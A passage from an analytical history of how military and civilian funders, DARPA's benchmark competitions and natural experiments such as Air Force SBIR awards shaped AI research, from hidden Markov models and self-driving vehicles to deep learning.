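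Someone who knows the probabilities in the model can work back from the signals to the likely states. The harder problem is to learn those probabilities from the signals alone. Lloyd Welch solved it in about 1963 at the Communications Research Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Princeton. According to IDA's timeline, the institute set up the division at the request of the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency. IDA's *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P* gives the division's purpose as applying mathematics to cryptology, the study of codes and ciphers.

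Jack Ferguson, who joined the division in 1962, explained the method in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). The program starts with guesses, which can be completely random. Using the current guesses and the whole sequence of signals, it estimates how often the process moved from each state to each other state. It then replaces the old probabilities with these proportions:

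new probability of moving from i to j = expected moves from i to j ÷ expected moves out of i

If the process left state 1 an estimated forty times, ten of them to state 2, the new probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 is 0.25. The program repeats the calculation with the new values. Leonard Baum, Welch's colleague, spent years looking for a proof that each round raises the probability of the observed signals under the model, or at least doesn't lower it. Jack Eagon, a summer visitor, eventually found one.

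The calculation is also fast. With 10 states and 100 signals there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of states, far too many to check one at a time. The method takes roughly 10,000 steps (100 × 10 × 10) because it combines all the paths that reach the same state at the same moment.

Codebreakers look for patterns in messages they cannot yet read, and IBM's recogniser similarly handled English without any account of what it meant. This resemblance does not establish that a codebreaker's outlook shaped the recogniser. Ferguson does not say which problem Welch designed the method for, only that Baum and others soon applied it to a second one. The IEEE Information Theory Society lists cryptanalysis among the method's uses, alongside speech processing and bioinformatics, but a list of uses is not evidence of what Welch had in mind.

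People with no connection to American codebreaking could also develop the mathematics. The Russian engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already published a way to infer the hidden states when the probabilities are known, in a paper Welch had never seen. In 1977 three statisticians published a more general version of the learning method. Codebreaking probably led to the method some years earlier than it would otherwise have appeared, but secrecy then slowed its spread because government censors had to clear every paper. Ferguson said that Welch and Baum never published a joint unclassified paper.

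Accounts differ on how hidden Markov models reached speech research. ETHW's *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* credits James Baker's reading of Baum's papers. But according to the Saras Institute, a project on the history of speech technology, Baker had worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses from 1963 to 1972. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and joined IBM in 1974. In little more than a decade, he worked in a codebreaking contractor, an ARPA-funded laboratory and a computer company, and took the mathematics with him largely unchanged. This is strong evidence that the method belonged to the researchers more than to any of their funders.

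### An eight-wheeled truck and a Mercedes van

While DARPA was commissioning an autonomous land vehicle for the Army under Strategic Computing, the aerospace engineer Ernst Dickmanns was in Munich developing a Mercedes van that could steer itself. From the late 1980s his group took part in PROMETHEUS, a large European research project on road traffic led by Daimler-Benz and other carmakers.

Dickmanns worked at the university of the German armed forces, which complicates this comparison between an army and an industry. The van was also running before PROMETHEUS money could have had much effect on it. In 1987 it reached about 96 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch of motorway.

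The vehicle that DARPA's contractor, the aerospace company Martin Marietta, ran near Denver was much slower. Roland and Shiman describe it as a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and powered by a diesel engine. At its first demonstration, in May 1985, it covered 1,016 metres of fairly straight road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour. DARPA claimed this was 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle.

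| | DARPA's land vehicle | Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab | Dickmanns's vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funder | DARPA | DARPA | German public money, then PROMETHEUS as well |
| Terrain | A paved test road, later open country | Paths and roads in a park | Motorways |
| Main sensors | Colour camera and laser range finder | Video camera and laser range finder | Several cameras with different fields of view |
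| How it found its way | Detected road edges, built a model of the scene and planned a path | Separate programs exchanged data through a central "whiteboard" | Predicted where the road should appear, then corrected the prediction |
| Speed | 20 km/h at most in November 1987 | 10 cm a second in early tests | About 96 km/h in 1987, and up to 130 km/h in traffic near Paris in 1994 |

Terrain explains much of the difference in speed. Motorways have smooth surfaces, clear markings and gentle curves. DARPA's vehicle had to handle a test road covered in dirt and asphalt patches, with a low autumn sun glinting off the pebbles. In the summer of 1987 it also crossed open country, which no motorway car had to do, choosing its own route from a digital map and avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks. This difference fits the funders' missions, since an army needs a vehicle that can leave the road and a carmaker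 mostly does not.

The control methods do not fit them nearly as well. Martin Marietta's software searched each image for the road's edges, calculated a centre line and passed it to a second program that planned the path. The University of Maryland supplied a series of methods for finding the road. The first sometimes produced a road that folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was flat, the third handled hills but not bends, and the fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

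Dickmanns's program kept a running estimate of the road's curvature and the vehicle's motion. It used this estimate to predict where the road markings should appear in the next image, checked only those small areas, and corrected the estimate based on the error. Engineers already used this technique, the Kalman filter, to track spacecraft and aircraft. It suited Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer, and needed far less computing than searching the whole image.

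DARPA estimated that vision for its vehicle would require 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when computers in 1983 could manage 30 to 40 million. It expected the new parallel computers in the same programme to make up the difference. The vehicle was partly meant to create demand for those computers, so a method that needed only a few small processors would have served that purpose badly. There is no evidence that anyone rejected such a method for this reason, and a simpler explanation is that DARPA's researchers used the methods they already knew.

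The demonstration schedule did more obvious damage. DARPA added a demonstration, probably to coincide with budget hearings in Congress, and Martin Marietta had to use parts it could buy immediately. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration and had little time to try the researchers' new software. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained in 1987 that the work was "too much demo-driven".

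This pressure came from DARPA's need for political support. The Army had no requirement for robot combat vehicles and took little interest. One officer objected that the machine was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. The officer misunderstood the purpose of an experiment, but the objection also suggests that the people who were supposed to use the vehicle had little influence on its design. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

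Carnegie Mellon's Navlab is the best test of what military money allowed, because DARPA paid for it too. Its managers wanted a cheap van that could fail without attracting attention, and the researchers were content to drive it at what they called a slow shuffle. In the early 1990s the university built a successor on an Army truck, with money from a new programme that the Army fully backed. It used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted, and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway, about the speed of Dickmanns's van a few years earlier. The funder was still military, and the changes that mattered were the highway, the neural networks and several years of better computers.

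### Opposite methods, the same department

Military funders backed different methods of building intelligence, which suggests that military money did not favour any one of them. ARPA's main laboratories mostly worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a program to manipulate, while the Navy paid for the best-known alternative.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s with support from the Office of Naval Research. It was a simple neural network, a set of connected units loosely based on nerve cells. The machine version had 400 light sensors in a square grid. A weight determined how much each input contributed to the answer. The machine adjusted the weights when the answer was wrong, so nobody had to specify what distinguished one shape from another.

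Supporters of the two approaches disagreed about almost everything, including whether a programmer should supply the knowledge or a machine should learn it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple versions of Rosenblatt's machine could not perform some apparently easy tasks. Minsky's laboratory depended on ARPA, so one part of the Defense Department was supporting critics of an idea that another part had funded.

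Koch and Peterson (2024) write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that throughout the period before 1987, government funders gave AI researchers huge grants with little oversight, and the field split into competing camps. This is what one would expect if the funders wanted results but had no strong view on how to get them. The funders may still have influenced all the camps in the same way, for example by encouraging an interest in machines that could recognise targets or replace human operators. Detecting such an influence would require comparing the camps with a group that had never taken defence money.

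Neural networks returned in the 1980s, again with help from the Navy. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding.

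The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, the company that had written the software for SAGE. Part of the money behind neural networks can therefore be traced to air defence. But the foundation was by then a private charity with no air-defence mission, so this military connection does not explain the research.

### Did the Air Force want machines that seek rewards?

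Reinforcement learning is a more interesting case because the Air Force supported an objective as well as a technique. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to maximize its total reward over time. Many of today's AI systems are trained partly in this way. If the goal of always getting more reward came from a military funder, that funder would have had a lasting influence of some importance on AI.

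Harry Klopf, a scientist who worked for the Air Force, argued in the 1970s that researchers had paid too much attention to systems that keep themselves in balance, as a thermostat does. He thought that living things, and even single nerve cells, try to maximise something like pleasure. The Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts to explore this theory. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who later wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, worked on the project.

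In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published an experiment in which a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. One part of the program learned to predict failure. Whenever the outlook it predicted improved or worsened, the change served as feedback for the part that chose the pushes, so the program could learn without waiting for the next fall.

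The pole-balancing task came from Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers at the University of Edinburgh, who had used it in the 1960s, though an engineer could see the pole as a missile or an aircraft. The idea of learning from reward is much older. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike studied how cats learned to escape from boxes and concluded that animals repeat actions that lead to satisfaction. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a draughts program that improved by comparing its successive estimates of who was winning, much as Barto and Sutton's program compared its predictions.

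The Air Force also paid, through RAND, for much of the mathematics of choosing a sequence of actions to maximise a total. Richard Bellman, who developed it there in the early 1950s, called it "dynamic programming". He wrote that he chose the name partly to hide his mathematical research from a Defense Secretary who hated the word "research". By his own account, then, he relabelled the work, though he told the story decades later.

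The Air Force funded research on reward-seeking agents, and one of its employees, Klopf, strongly encouraged the work when few people in AI were interested. But the Air Force's mission probably did not shape the idea. Klopf's argument was about brains, and psychologists, game-players and economists had all described behaviour as maximising something without any help from the armed forces. A contract in which the Air Force asked for a maximising system to control a weapon, and rejected one that kept itself in balance, would be a reason to reconsider this conclusion.

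### Canada's patience

Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in American AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (now CIFAR) supported him there. It is a civilian organisation that pays researchers from different universities to work together on long-term questions. In 2004 it started a programme on neural computation led by Hinton. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two other leading neural network researchers, joined it.

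Hinton worked on the same kind of neural network with civilian funding as he had when the Navy was one of his funders. These networks learned by adjusting their weights, and these methods later suited advertising companies and armies equally well. CIFAR probably affected the timing of the research. Most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks by 2004, and a funder that wanted a working product within a few years would have had little reason to choose them. CIFAR could wait because its mission did not require it to deliver a product. How much difference this made is uncertain, since LeCun had developed networks at Bell Laboratories that read handwritten cheques, and faster processors and larger collections of images would have helped the method whoever was paying.

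## How DARPA's benchmarks changed speech and language research

In 1985 DARPA had only a small budget for speech recognition, and the field had never recovered from a 1969 attack by J. R. Pierce, who compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, wanted to see immediately what the agency's money had bought, so he proposed that researchers compete on a benchmark. DARPA ran most of its speech and language research this way from 1987, and much of AI later adopted the practice.

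### One task and one score

According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA chose a practical problem and reduced it to a task that teams could manage and officials could score. For speech recognition, the task was to transcribe a set of recordings. All the teams trained their systems on the same data, then ran them on recordings the systems had never seen. The team whose system got the most words right won the grant, and every team had to explain its methods to the others.

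The unseen recordings mattered because a program can do very well on sentences its builders have studied, even if it can't handle new ones. According to the summary of a talk at a meeting of the AAAS (2011), an American scientific society, the method began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". Pierce had accused speech researchers of using glamour and deceit to attract money. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, argues that nobody could have funded any other sort of programme in America at the time.

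Counting the words a program got wrong was a crude way to score it, because every error counted equally. If a caller asked, "Is there a flight to Boston on Monday?", a program that transcribed "a flight" as "the flight" and one that transcribed "Boston" as "Austin" would each have one word wrong. Only the second mistake would have mattered under the rules of ARPA's speech programme of the 1970s, which counted errors in meaning. But counting wrong words was easy and didn't require anyone to agree on what a sentence meant.

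Shared tests existed before DARPA's benchmarks. Church and Hestness (2019) point out in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that weapons scientists had compared computers on the Livermore Loops since the early 1970s, and that researchers on document search had used shared tasks since the 1960s. Liberman writes in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* that DARPA invented this way of organising research. That is probably true of the combination of a regular contest, unseen data, open entry and government money.

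DARPA's open competitions gave it influence over researchers it did not fund. In *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), a former programme manager explains that funded teams had to attend and present their results, but outsiders could also take part if they followed the same rules and let someone else judge their systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, usually did the judging. Outsiders entered at their own expense because a good result often led to DARPA funding later and could impress other funders. A count of DARPA's grants would miss some of the research its competitions shaped.

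### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. Two teams entered. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon used hand-written rules, and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) used a hidden Markov model, the statistical method with roots in a codebreaking contractor. BBN's system got slightly more words right, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model won clearly.

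This account comes from Koch and Peterson, whose interviewees included John Makhoul, a lead scientist at BBN who helped build the winning system. Makhoul recalled that linguists used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering". People who ran or won the competitions have written or supplied much of this history, so it may overstate the contrast between a backward-looking field and a decisive test. Wayne himself wrote an account with the linguist Mark Liberman. According to a summary by AAAI, which published it, they attribute the success of language technology to DARPA's clear numerical goals, steady funding and common tasks, together with more data and faster computers.

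IBM and the Bakers had already built recognisers with hidden Markov models before the contests, but researchers lacked a result that people with other theories would accept. The new score gave them one. It may also have favoured hidden Markov models, the winning approach, because a statistical model can predict words well without any account of what they mean.

There is no sign that Wayne, DARPA's manager, favoured a codebreaker's method, although both he and the mathematics behind it had links to the National Security Agency. Once he had chosen the task, the test left him little room for favouritism.

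### The user a test assumes

Scoring systems favor some kinds of output over others, and which kind is better depends on who will use the output. DARPA's language competitions show how a test can contain an unstated design assumption about the user.

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) began in 1987 at a Navy research centre, with DARPA's support. Teams had to take part in the evaluation to attend. Their programs read texts about events and filled in a template for each one with details such as the place, the date and the people involved. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) evaluations, which DARPA sponsored from 1990 to 1994, people asked a computer aloud about flight times and fares, and it looked up the answers in a database.

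Document search can be scored in different ways, which suit different users. Researchers test a program by giving it a query and a collection in which people have already marked the relevant documents. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the program returns. Suppose a collection has 20 relevant documents. One program returns ten documents, eight of them relevant, so its precision is 80 per cent and its recall is 40 per cent. Another returns 100 documents, 18 of them relevant, so its precision is 18 per cent and its recall is 90 per cent. A student who wants something to read would choose the first program, while an investigator who must not miss anything would choose the second and accept reading 82 irrelevant documents.

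A third score, reciprocal rank, depends only on where the first relevant document appears. It is 1 if that document comes first in the list, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third. Organisers of search competitions, such as NIST's TREC conferences, must choose scores like these before they can say which program is best.

| What the test counts | Whom a high score would serve |
|---|---|
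| Words transcribed correctly | Someone who needs a written record of what people said |
| Correct entries in a template (MUC) | Someone who collects the same facts from many reports |
| Correct answers about flights and fares (ATIS) | A traveller whose question the database can answer |
| Recall in document search | Someone who cannot afford to miss a document |
| Reciprocal rank in document search | Someone who needs one good document quickly |

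The MUC user resembles an intelligence clerk, which fits the Navy's and DARPA's missions. But the ATIS user is an ordinary airline passenger, although a defence agency paid for the test. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA looked for problems with obvious commercial as well as military uses, so inferring the sponsor from the user is unreliable.

MUC and ATIS both assume that someone can decide in advance what form a useful answer will take. In MUC, a program that extracted important but unexpected information from a report got no credit if the template had no slot for it. This assumption suits any organiser who has to score many systems by the same rules, so it probably comes more from the needs of a competition than from those of defence.

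### Following the people

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) tested how the competitions affected the field by tracking which researchers wrote about which topics. It analyzed papers from 1980 to 2008 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on computers and language. The full archive held about 13,000 papers by roughly 11,000 authors.

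A program sorted the papers' vocabulary into 100 topics. Two senior researchers named the topics and threw out 27 that had no real subject, such as one made up of pronouns. A paper belonged to any topic that made up at least a tenth of its content, and an author belonged to all the topics of his or her papers. For each year, Anderson and colleagues counted the people who wrote on both topics in each pair, then compared the patterns between years.

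They followed individual researchers because paper counts cannot show how two trends are connected. If papers on grammar decline while papers on statistics increase, the two changes may have separate causes. In the slides for the study, they argue that tracking individuals supports stronger claims, since it shows whether researchers left one subject for the other.

The field's research fell into four periods, one of which, 1989 to 1994, coincided with MUC, ATIS and a series of DARPA workshops. Researchers moved into these government-sponsored topics at the end of the 1980s. Some who had worked on MUC then moved into a group of topics on probabilistic methods, which at that stage mostly concerned measures and experiments. Others went on to train programs to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. The field largely stopped publishing on the competition topics when the competitions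 ended, so work on air travel queries and template filling did not last as long as the practice of measuring results.

The study also measured how many people stayed from one three-year period to the next:

author retention = people who published in both periods ÷ people who published in either

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and David publish in the first period, and Carla, David, Eve and Farid in the second. Two people appear in both periods and six in at least one, so retention is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. If four more newcomers had published in the second period, retention would have been 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2, even though nobody else had left. So an influx of newcomers lowers retention in the period when they arrive.

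Retention nevertheless jumped when the competitions began, meaning that people were publishing repeatedly. It fell after the competitions ended, though not to its earlier level, and peaked after 2002. Anderson and colleagues included only authors with at least ten papers in their main calculation, but they saw a similar pattern without that restriction. They attribute the first jump to DARPA's money and suggest that industry's interest, along with government funding, may explain the later rise.

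They then looked at the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989. Half were speech researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published in the archive again after the competitions ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by switching to written language processing. The study's conclusion describes those who remained as "a large percentage", which overstates 36 per cent. Nine productive researchers can still change a field, particularly if they train students, but the study did not trace their students.

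Part of the influx may also reflect the archive's inclusion of papers from DARPA's own speech and language workshops. These ran from 1989 to 1994, and DARPA strongly encouraged its grantees to join them. A speech researcher could therefore seem to enter computational linguistics in 1989 and leave it in 1994 without changing their work. This would exaggerate both the arrival and the departure of speech researchers, and perhaps make the period's boundaries look sharper than they were. It cannot explain the nine who stayed or the MUC researchers who took up new subjects, who are the best evidence that the competitions had a lasting effect.

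The Air Force also promoted evaluation. In June 1991 its Rome Laboratory sponsored a workshop on the subject alongside the ACL's annual meeting. According to Neal and Walter, more than 60 people attended.

### From patient money to yearly metrics

Publication records cannot show how researchers felt about the change. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), speaking to each for about an hour between November 2022 and May 2023. They chose some participants for variety and found others through recommendations. About 69 per cent worked at universities and the rest in industry.

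The older academics remembered a small field centred on a few American institutions, where everyone knew each other. One called DARPA's funding then "patient money", because the agency did not require specific results. Researchers built small demonstrations, and the audience judged them by whether they did something no machine had done before. The same person said that under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, the attitude became "show me the metrics", with tests every year.

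These memories simplify the history. George Heilmeier was already asking for "mid-term exams" in 1975, and DARPA's speech competitions began fourteen years before Tether took over. Other interviewees gave the credit to Wayne and Sears. In the prepared text of a July 2002 conference speech, *DARPA State of the Union* (Tether, 2002), Tether also said he had been hired to bring back "high-risk, high-payoff programs". The speech does not refute the interviewee, since a director can want risky projects and still measure them annually, but it makes yearly metrics weaker evidence that DARPA no longer wanted to take risks. Perhaps the demand for metrics reached different research groups at different times.

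The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change had been good. Some regretted that funders stopped supporting ideas that did not score well immediately. They said neural networks, which languished until about 2011, suffered most. Others said that benchmarks had brought people together to exchange ideas and helped the field drop methods that were elegant but did not work. Most still considered benchmarks necessary, but nearly all thought them increasingly inadequate. One complained that the typical paper now had to aim for "another 2%" and a bold entry in a table.

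Both sides could be right about their own projects. A common test helps people compare finished systems but harms researchers whose ideas need five more years of work. The former DARPA manager made much the same criticism in 2010, writing that competition tends to "circle the wagons" instead of sending them out to search widely. The manager thought the National Science Foundation was the better place for new approaches, and that researchers could "graduate" to DARPA once they had something to show. This arrangement depends on another funder being willing to support the early work.

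The interviews also suggest that the field's growth, independent of DARPA, gave researchers a reason to adopt benchmarks. In a small field, people can judge work by knowing who did it, but strangers need some other basis for comparison. The number of people publishing each year in the ACL's conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Most of that growth came long after 1987, however, so it better explains why researchers kept using benchmarks than why they started.

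### Did benchmarks produce the concentration on deep learning?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into a "monoculture" devoted to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. When a high score is the main way to get published, a researcher's safest course is to make a small improvement to the best existing system. Larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, so researchers and companies kept enlarging them. Systems earned little credit for other qualities, such as being easy to explain or learning from few examples.

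A change in how researchers presented results shows how this could happen. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. One method might reach 80 per cent accuracy with a thousand examples and 85 per cent with a million, while another reaches 60 per cent and then 95 per cent. A learning curve shows that the first is better with little data and the second with a lot. A benchmark table usually gives only the final scores, 85 and 95, so the first method looks worse overall.

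Besides their 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for words associated with five approaches to AI, then estimated how fast papers on each were appearing. The rate for deep learning surged from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank.

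These counts are much stronger evidence of the concentration than of its cause. They begin six years after DARPA's first competition, so they can't show what the field was like before it. They also cover two decades in which researchers used benchmarks and still worked on many kinds of model. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s, support vector machines later in that decade, and more elaborate Bayesian models in the 2000s. If benchmarks alone caused a monoculture, it should have appeared well before 2013.

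Koch and Peterson say the delay occurred because peer review and mathematical theory still rewarded other qualities, and because no method could yet exploit very large amounts of data and computing. That is plausible, but it means chips and data deserve much of the credit. Andrew Ng and his students showed in the late 2000s that graphics chips designed for video games could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. ImageNet then supplied 1.3 million labelled photographs. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. It was similar in design to a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but had about 60 million adjustable weights instead of 10,000.

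A simpler explanation for the concentration on deep learning is therefore that it worked much better. LeCun defended it on this ground in 2017, comparing researchers who stick to methods they can analyse mathematically with someone who looks for lost keys only where there is light. Researchers could have switched to deep learning because it made far fewer mistakes, without pressure from a funder.

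This explanation is hard to separate from benchmarks, however, because ImageNet was one. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution. Without an agreed test, AlexNet's builders would still have had a better program, but their rivals could have disputed that for years. The competition probably made the switch faster and more complete, but it is much more doubtful that researchers would otherwise have rejected the method.

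There is also evidence that benchmarks once discouraged work on neural networks. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe how support vector machines scored better on the tests of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which drew researchers away from neural networks, the method that later prevailed. Neural machine translation was similarly delayed. Researchers had tried it by 1997, but it did not become competitive until around 2014, when other researchers had developed the necessary chips, data and training methods. A new approach had to outperform systems that people had spent years adjusting.

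Shared tests attract researchers to whatever method scores best at the time, whether or not it uses neural networks. The attraction is strongest when one method leads everywhere, as deep learning did after 2012. Lotfi and colleagues' examples also show that benchmarks never completely controlled what researchers published. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) introduced a method in which two neural networks learn by competing, but did not claim that it produced better images than existing methods. A reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning.

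The newer version of Koch and Peterson's study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, gives a more two-sided explanation, describing a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy that large networks were good at, while the networks' opacity made it harder for reviewers to judge them in any other way. This fits the dates better than the idea that DARPA's competitions led directly to deep learning. The new abstract refers to accuracy on "commercial tasks", where the 2024 version referred to tasks of military and commercial interest.

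Comparing fields that adopted benchmarks at different times would better test whether benchmarks narrowed research. Researchers on document search used shared tasks from the 1960s, speech researchers from the 1980s and computational linguists from the 1990s, while according to Church and Hestness the main conference on neural networks was mostly theoretical until fairly recently. If benchmarks were the main cause, the earliest adopters should have narrowed first. But deep learning took over in speech, vision and language within a few years of each other, which suggests a common cause that reached them all at about the same time, such as faster chips. Koch and Peterson combined their 14 conferences in one analysis, so their published trends do not settle whether benchmarks were the main cause.

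### What became normal in a paper

The competitions more plausibly narrowed what counts as a result. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Kenneth Church helped found a group in 1993 to make room for work based on data. He later wrote that the group had succeeded so well that "now there is no longer much room for anything else". This narrowing happened well before deep learning became dominant, so graphics chips and giant datasets cannot explain it.

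DARPA's part in the change is easy to trace in speech recognition, through Sears's proposal and Wayne's contests, and in language processing, through the researchers who moved on from MUC. The practice continued after DARPA no longer controlled it. Netflix and Yelp later sponsored their own competitions, and other organisations began to produce the data. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had examined about 400 institutions said that about 12 of them had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

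It is less certain what another funder would have done. IBM measured its speech systems carefully, but a company has less reason to pay for a test that helps its competitors. The National Science Foundation relied on other scientists' judgement and tended to fund varied approaches. Document search researchers, however, had developed shared tests by drawing on librarianship and computer science. Speech researchers would probably have adopted something similar eventually, perhaps with less emphasis on a single score.

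DARPA's need to defend its spending explains its use of benchmarks better than its military mission does. A health agency or a charity with a discredited subject and a small budget might have wanted the same protection. DARPA demanded demonstrations of its autonomous vehicle for similar reasons, but a demonstration impressed visitors for a day, while a benchmark's dataset and scoring program remained available to anyone.

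Lotfi and colleagues think the inherited practice is a particular problem for research on AI safety. A recording has a correct transcript whoever does the scoring, but people must first work out the criteria for whether a system is safe or follows their intentions. They warn that nobody has yet shown that higher scores on safety benchmarks correspond to real progress, as they did in speech recognition. Their claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and it applies to some safety questions more than others. An evaluator can check whether a model revealed a password it was supposed to protect, but it is much harder to write an answer key for whether the model gave good advice to someone with conflicting aims.

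## Natural experiments in research funding

Historians can compare teams that had different funders, but they cannot assign funders to teams. Economists who study research funding have the same problem, so they look for natural experiments, in which chance or an unrelated decision determines who gets the money. The results below come mostly from medicine, defence technology and university science. They help with a question that AI's history leaves open, whether accepting a funder's money changes the work researchers do.

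### Why funded teams make a poor comparison

Suppose an agency funds 100 of its 500 applicants, and five years later 40 of the winners and 40 of the 400 rejected applicants hold a patent. The winners patented four times as often, but the grants may not be the reason. Reviewers try to choose strong teams, which would probably have patented more even without help. Babina, He and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* that a field full of new opportunities tends to attract more money and produce more results, so the two can rise together even if the money makes no difference.

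Selection makes it particularly hard to tell whether a funder's mission shaped the research it paid for. A navy that wants better sonar will fund people who already study sound in water. Their later papers will suit the navy even if the grants did not change their plans.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an award avoids much of this. If an agency scores applications out of 100 and funds those with 80 or more, a team with 95 will differ in many ways from a team with 40, but teams with 80 and 79 should be almost equally good. If later results rise gradually with the score but jump between 79 and 80, the award probably caused the jump. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It works only if nobody can adjust scores to get a favoured applicant past the cutoff, and its results apply most directly to applicants who narrowly won or lost.

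### Two ways for the Air Force to ask

*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study US Air Force awards under the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), a federal scheme for small firms. The Air Force had always asked for highly specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Both kinds of award paid for a first study, after which the winner could apply for a larger sum to build a prototype.

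Evaluators judged both kinds of proposal in the same way, giving separate scores for the technology, the team and the commercial potential. The Air Force then funded as many of the top proposals as its budget allowed. For 81 per cent of applicants, at least one score was out of line with the result; for example, a losing proposal might have scored higher on technology than a winning one. A single evaluator would therefore have struggled to manipulate the outcome. Applicants did not bunch just above the funding cutoff, and firms on either side of it had similar histories.

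The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 entered 328 specified competitions and 1,056 entered six open ones. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. The last two columns of the table show how much winning changed a firm's chances, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Specified award | Open award |
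|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Howell and colleagues also express each effect as a percentage of the average, so the averages can be checked. For contracts, 11.4 points is 69 per cent of the average, which implies an average of about 16.5 per cent. For patents, 8.9 points is 79 per cent of the average, which implies about 11.3 per cent. Both match the table apart from rounding. For venture capital, their 2024 manuscript lists 11.8 points as 178 per cent of the average, which implies an average below 7 per cent. But the average in the results is 9.2 per cent, and 11.8 is 128 per cent of that, so the 178 is probably a misprint.

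These averages include winners, so they are only a rough guide to a firm's chances without an award, but they do show that the effects are large. Near the cutoff, about one open award in nine led to a defence contract that the firm would not otherwise have had. Larger awards cannot explain this, since an open award was worth about $50,000 and a specified one $150,000.

The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. The 20-point gap between the two kinds of award in their effect on contracts could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 39 points. When Howell and colleagues used all 21,365 proposals made since 2003, including those from repeat winners, they found that an open award raised the chance of a contract by about 7 points. In a March 2023 draft, they had estimated the effects at 9.8 points for contracts and 6 for venture capital.

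"Contract" is also a loose measure of whether the military adopted a technology, because the later contract may be for a different one. Aevum, a rocket company, won an open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months is very little time for a first study to produce anything the Air Force could use, though the award may have helped the firm find a buyer.

Specified awards had no positive effect on contracts, venture capital or patents, but they made further SBIR awards more likely. The evidence for that increase is fairly weak in the main sample and stronger in the years before open competitions began, when winning raised the chance of another award by 5.7 percentage points. Critics call firms that rely on these awards "SBIR mills". A firm that has learned to answer one agency's list of needs has less reason to look for other customers, so a funder can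 have a lasting effect on a company without getting a useful product from it.

### Did openness make the difference?

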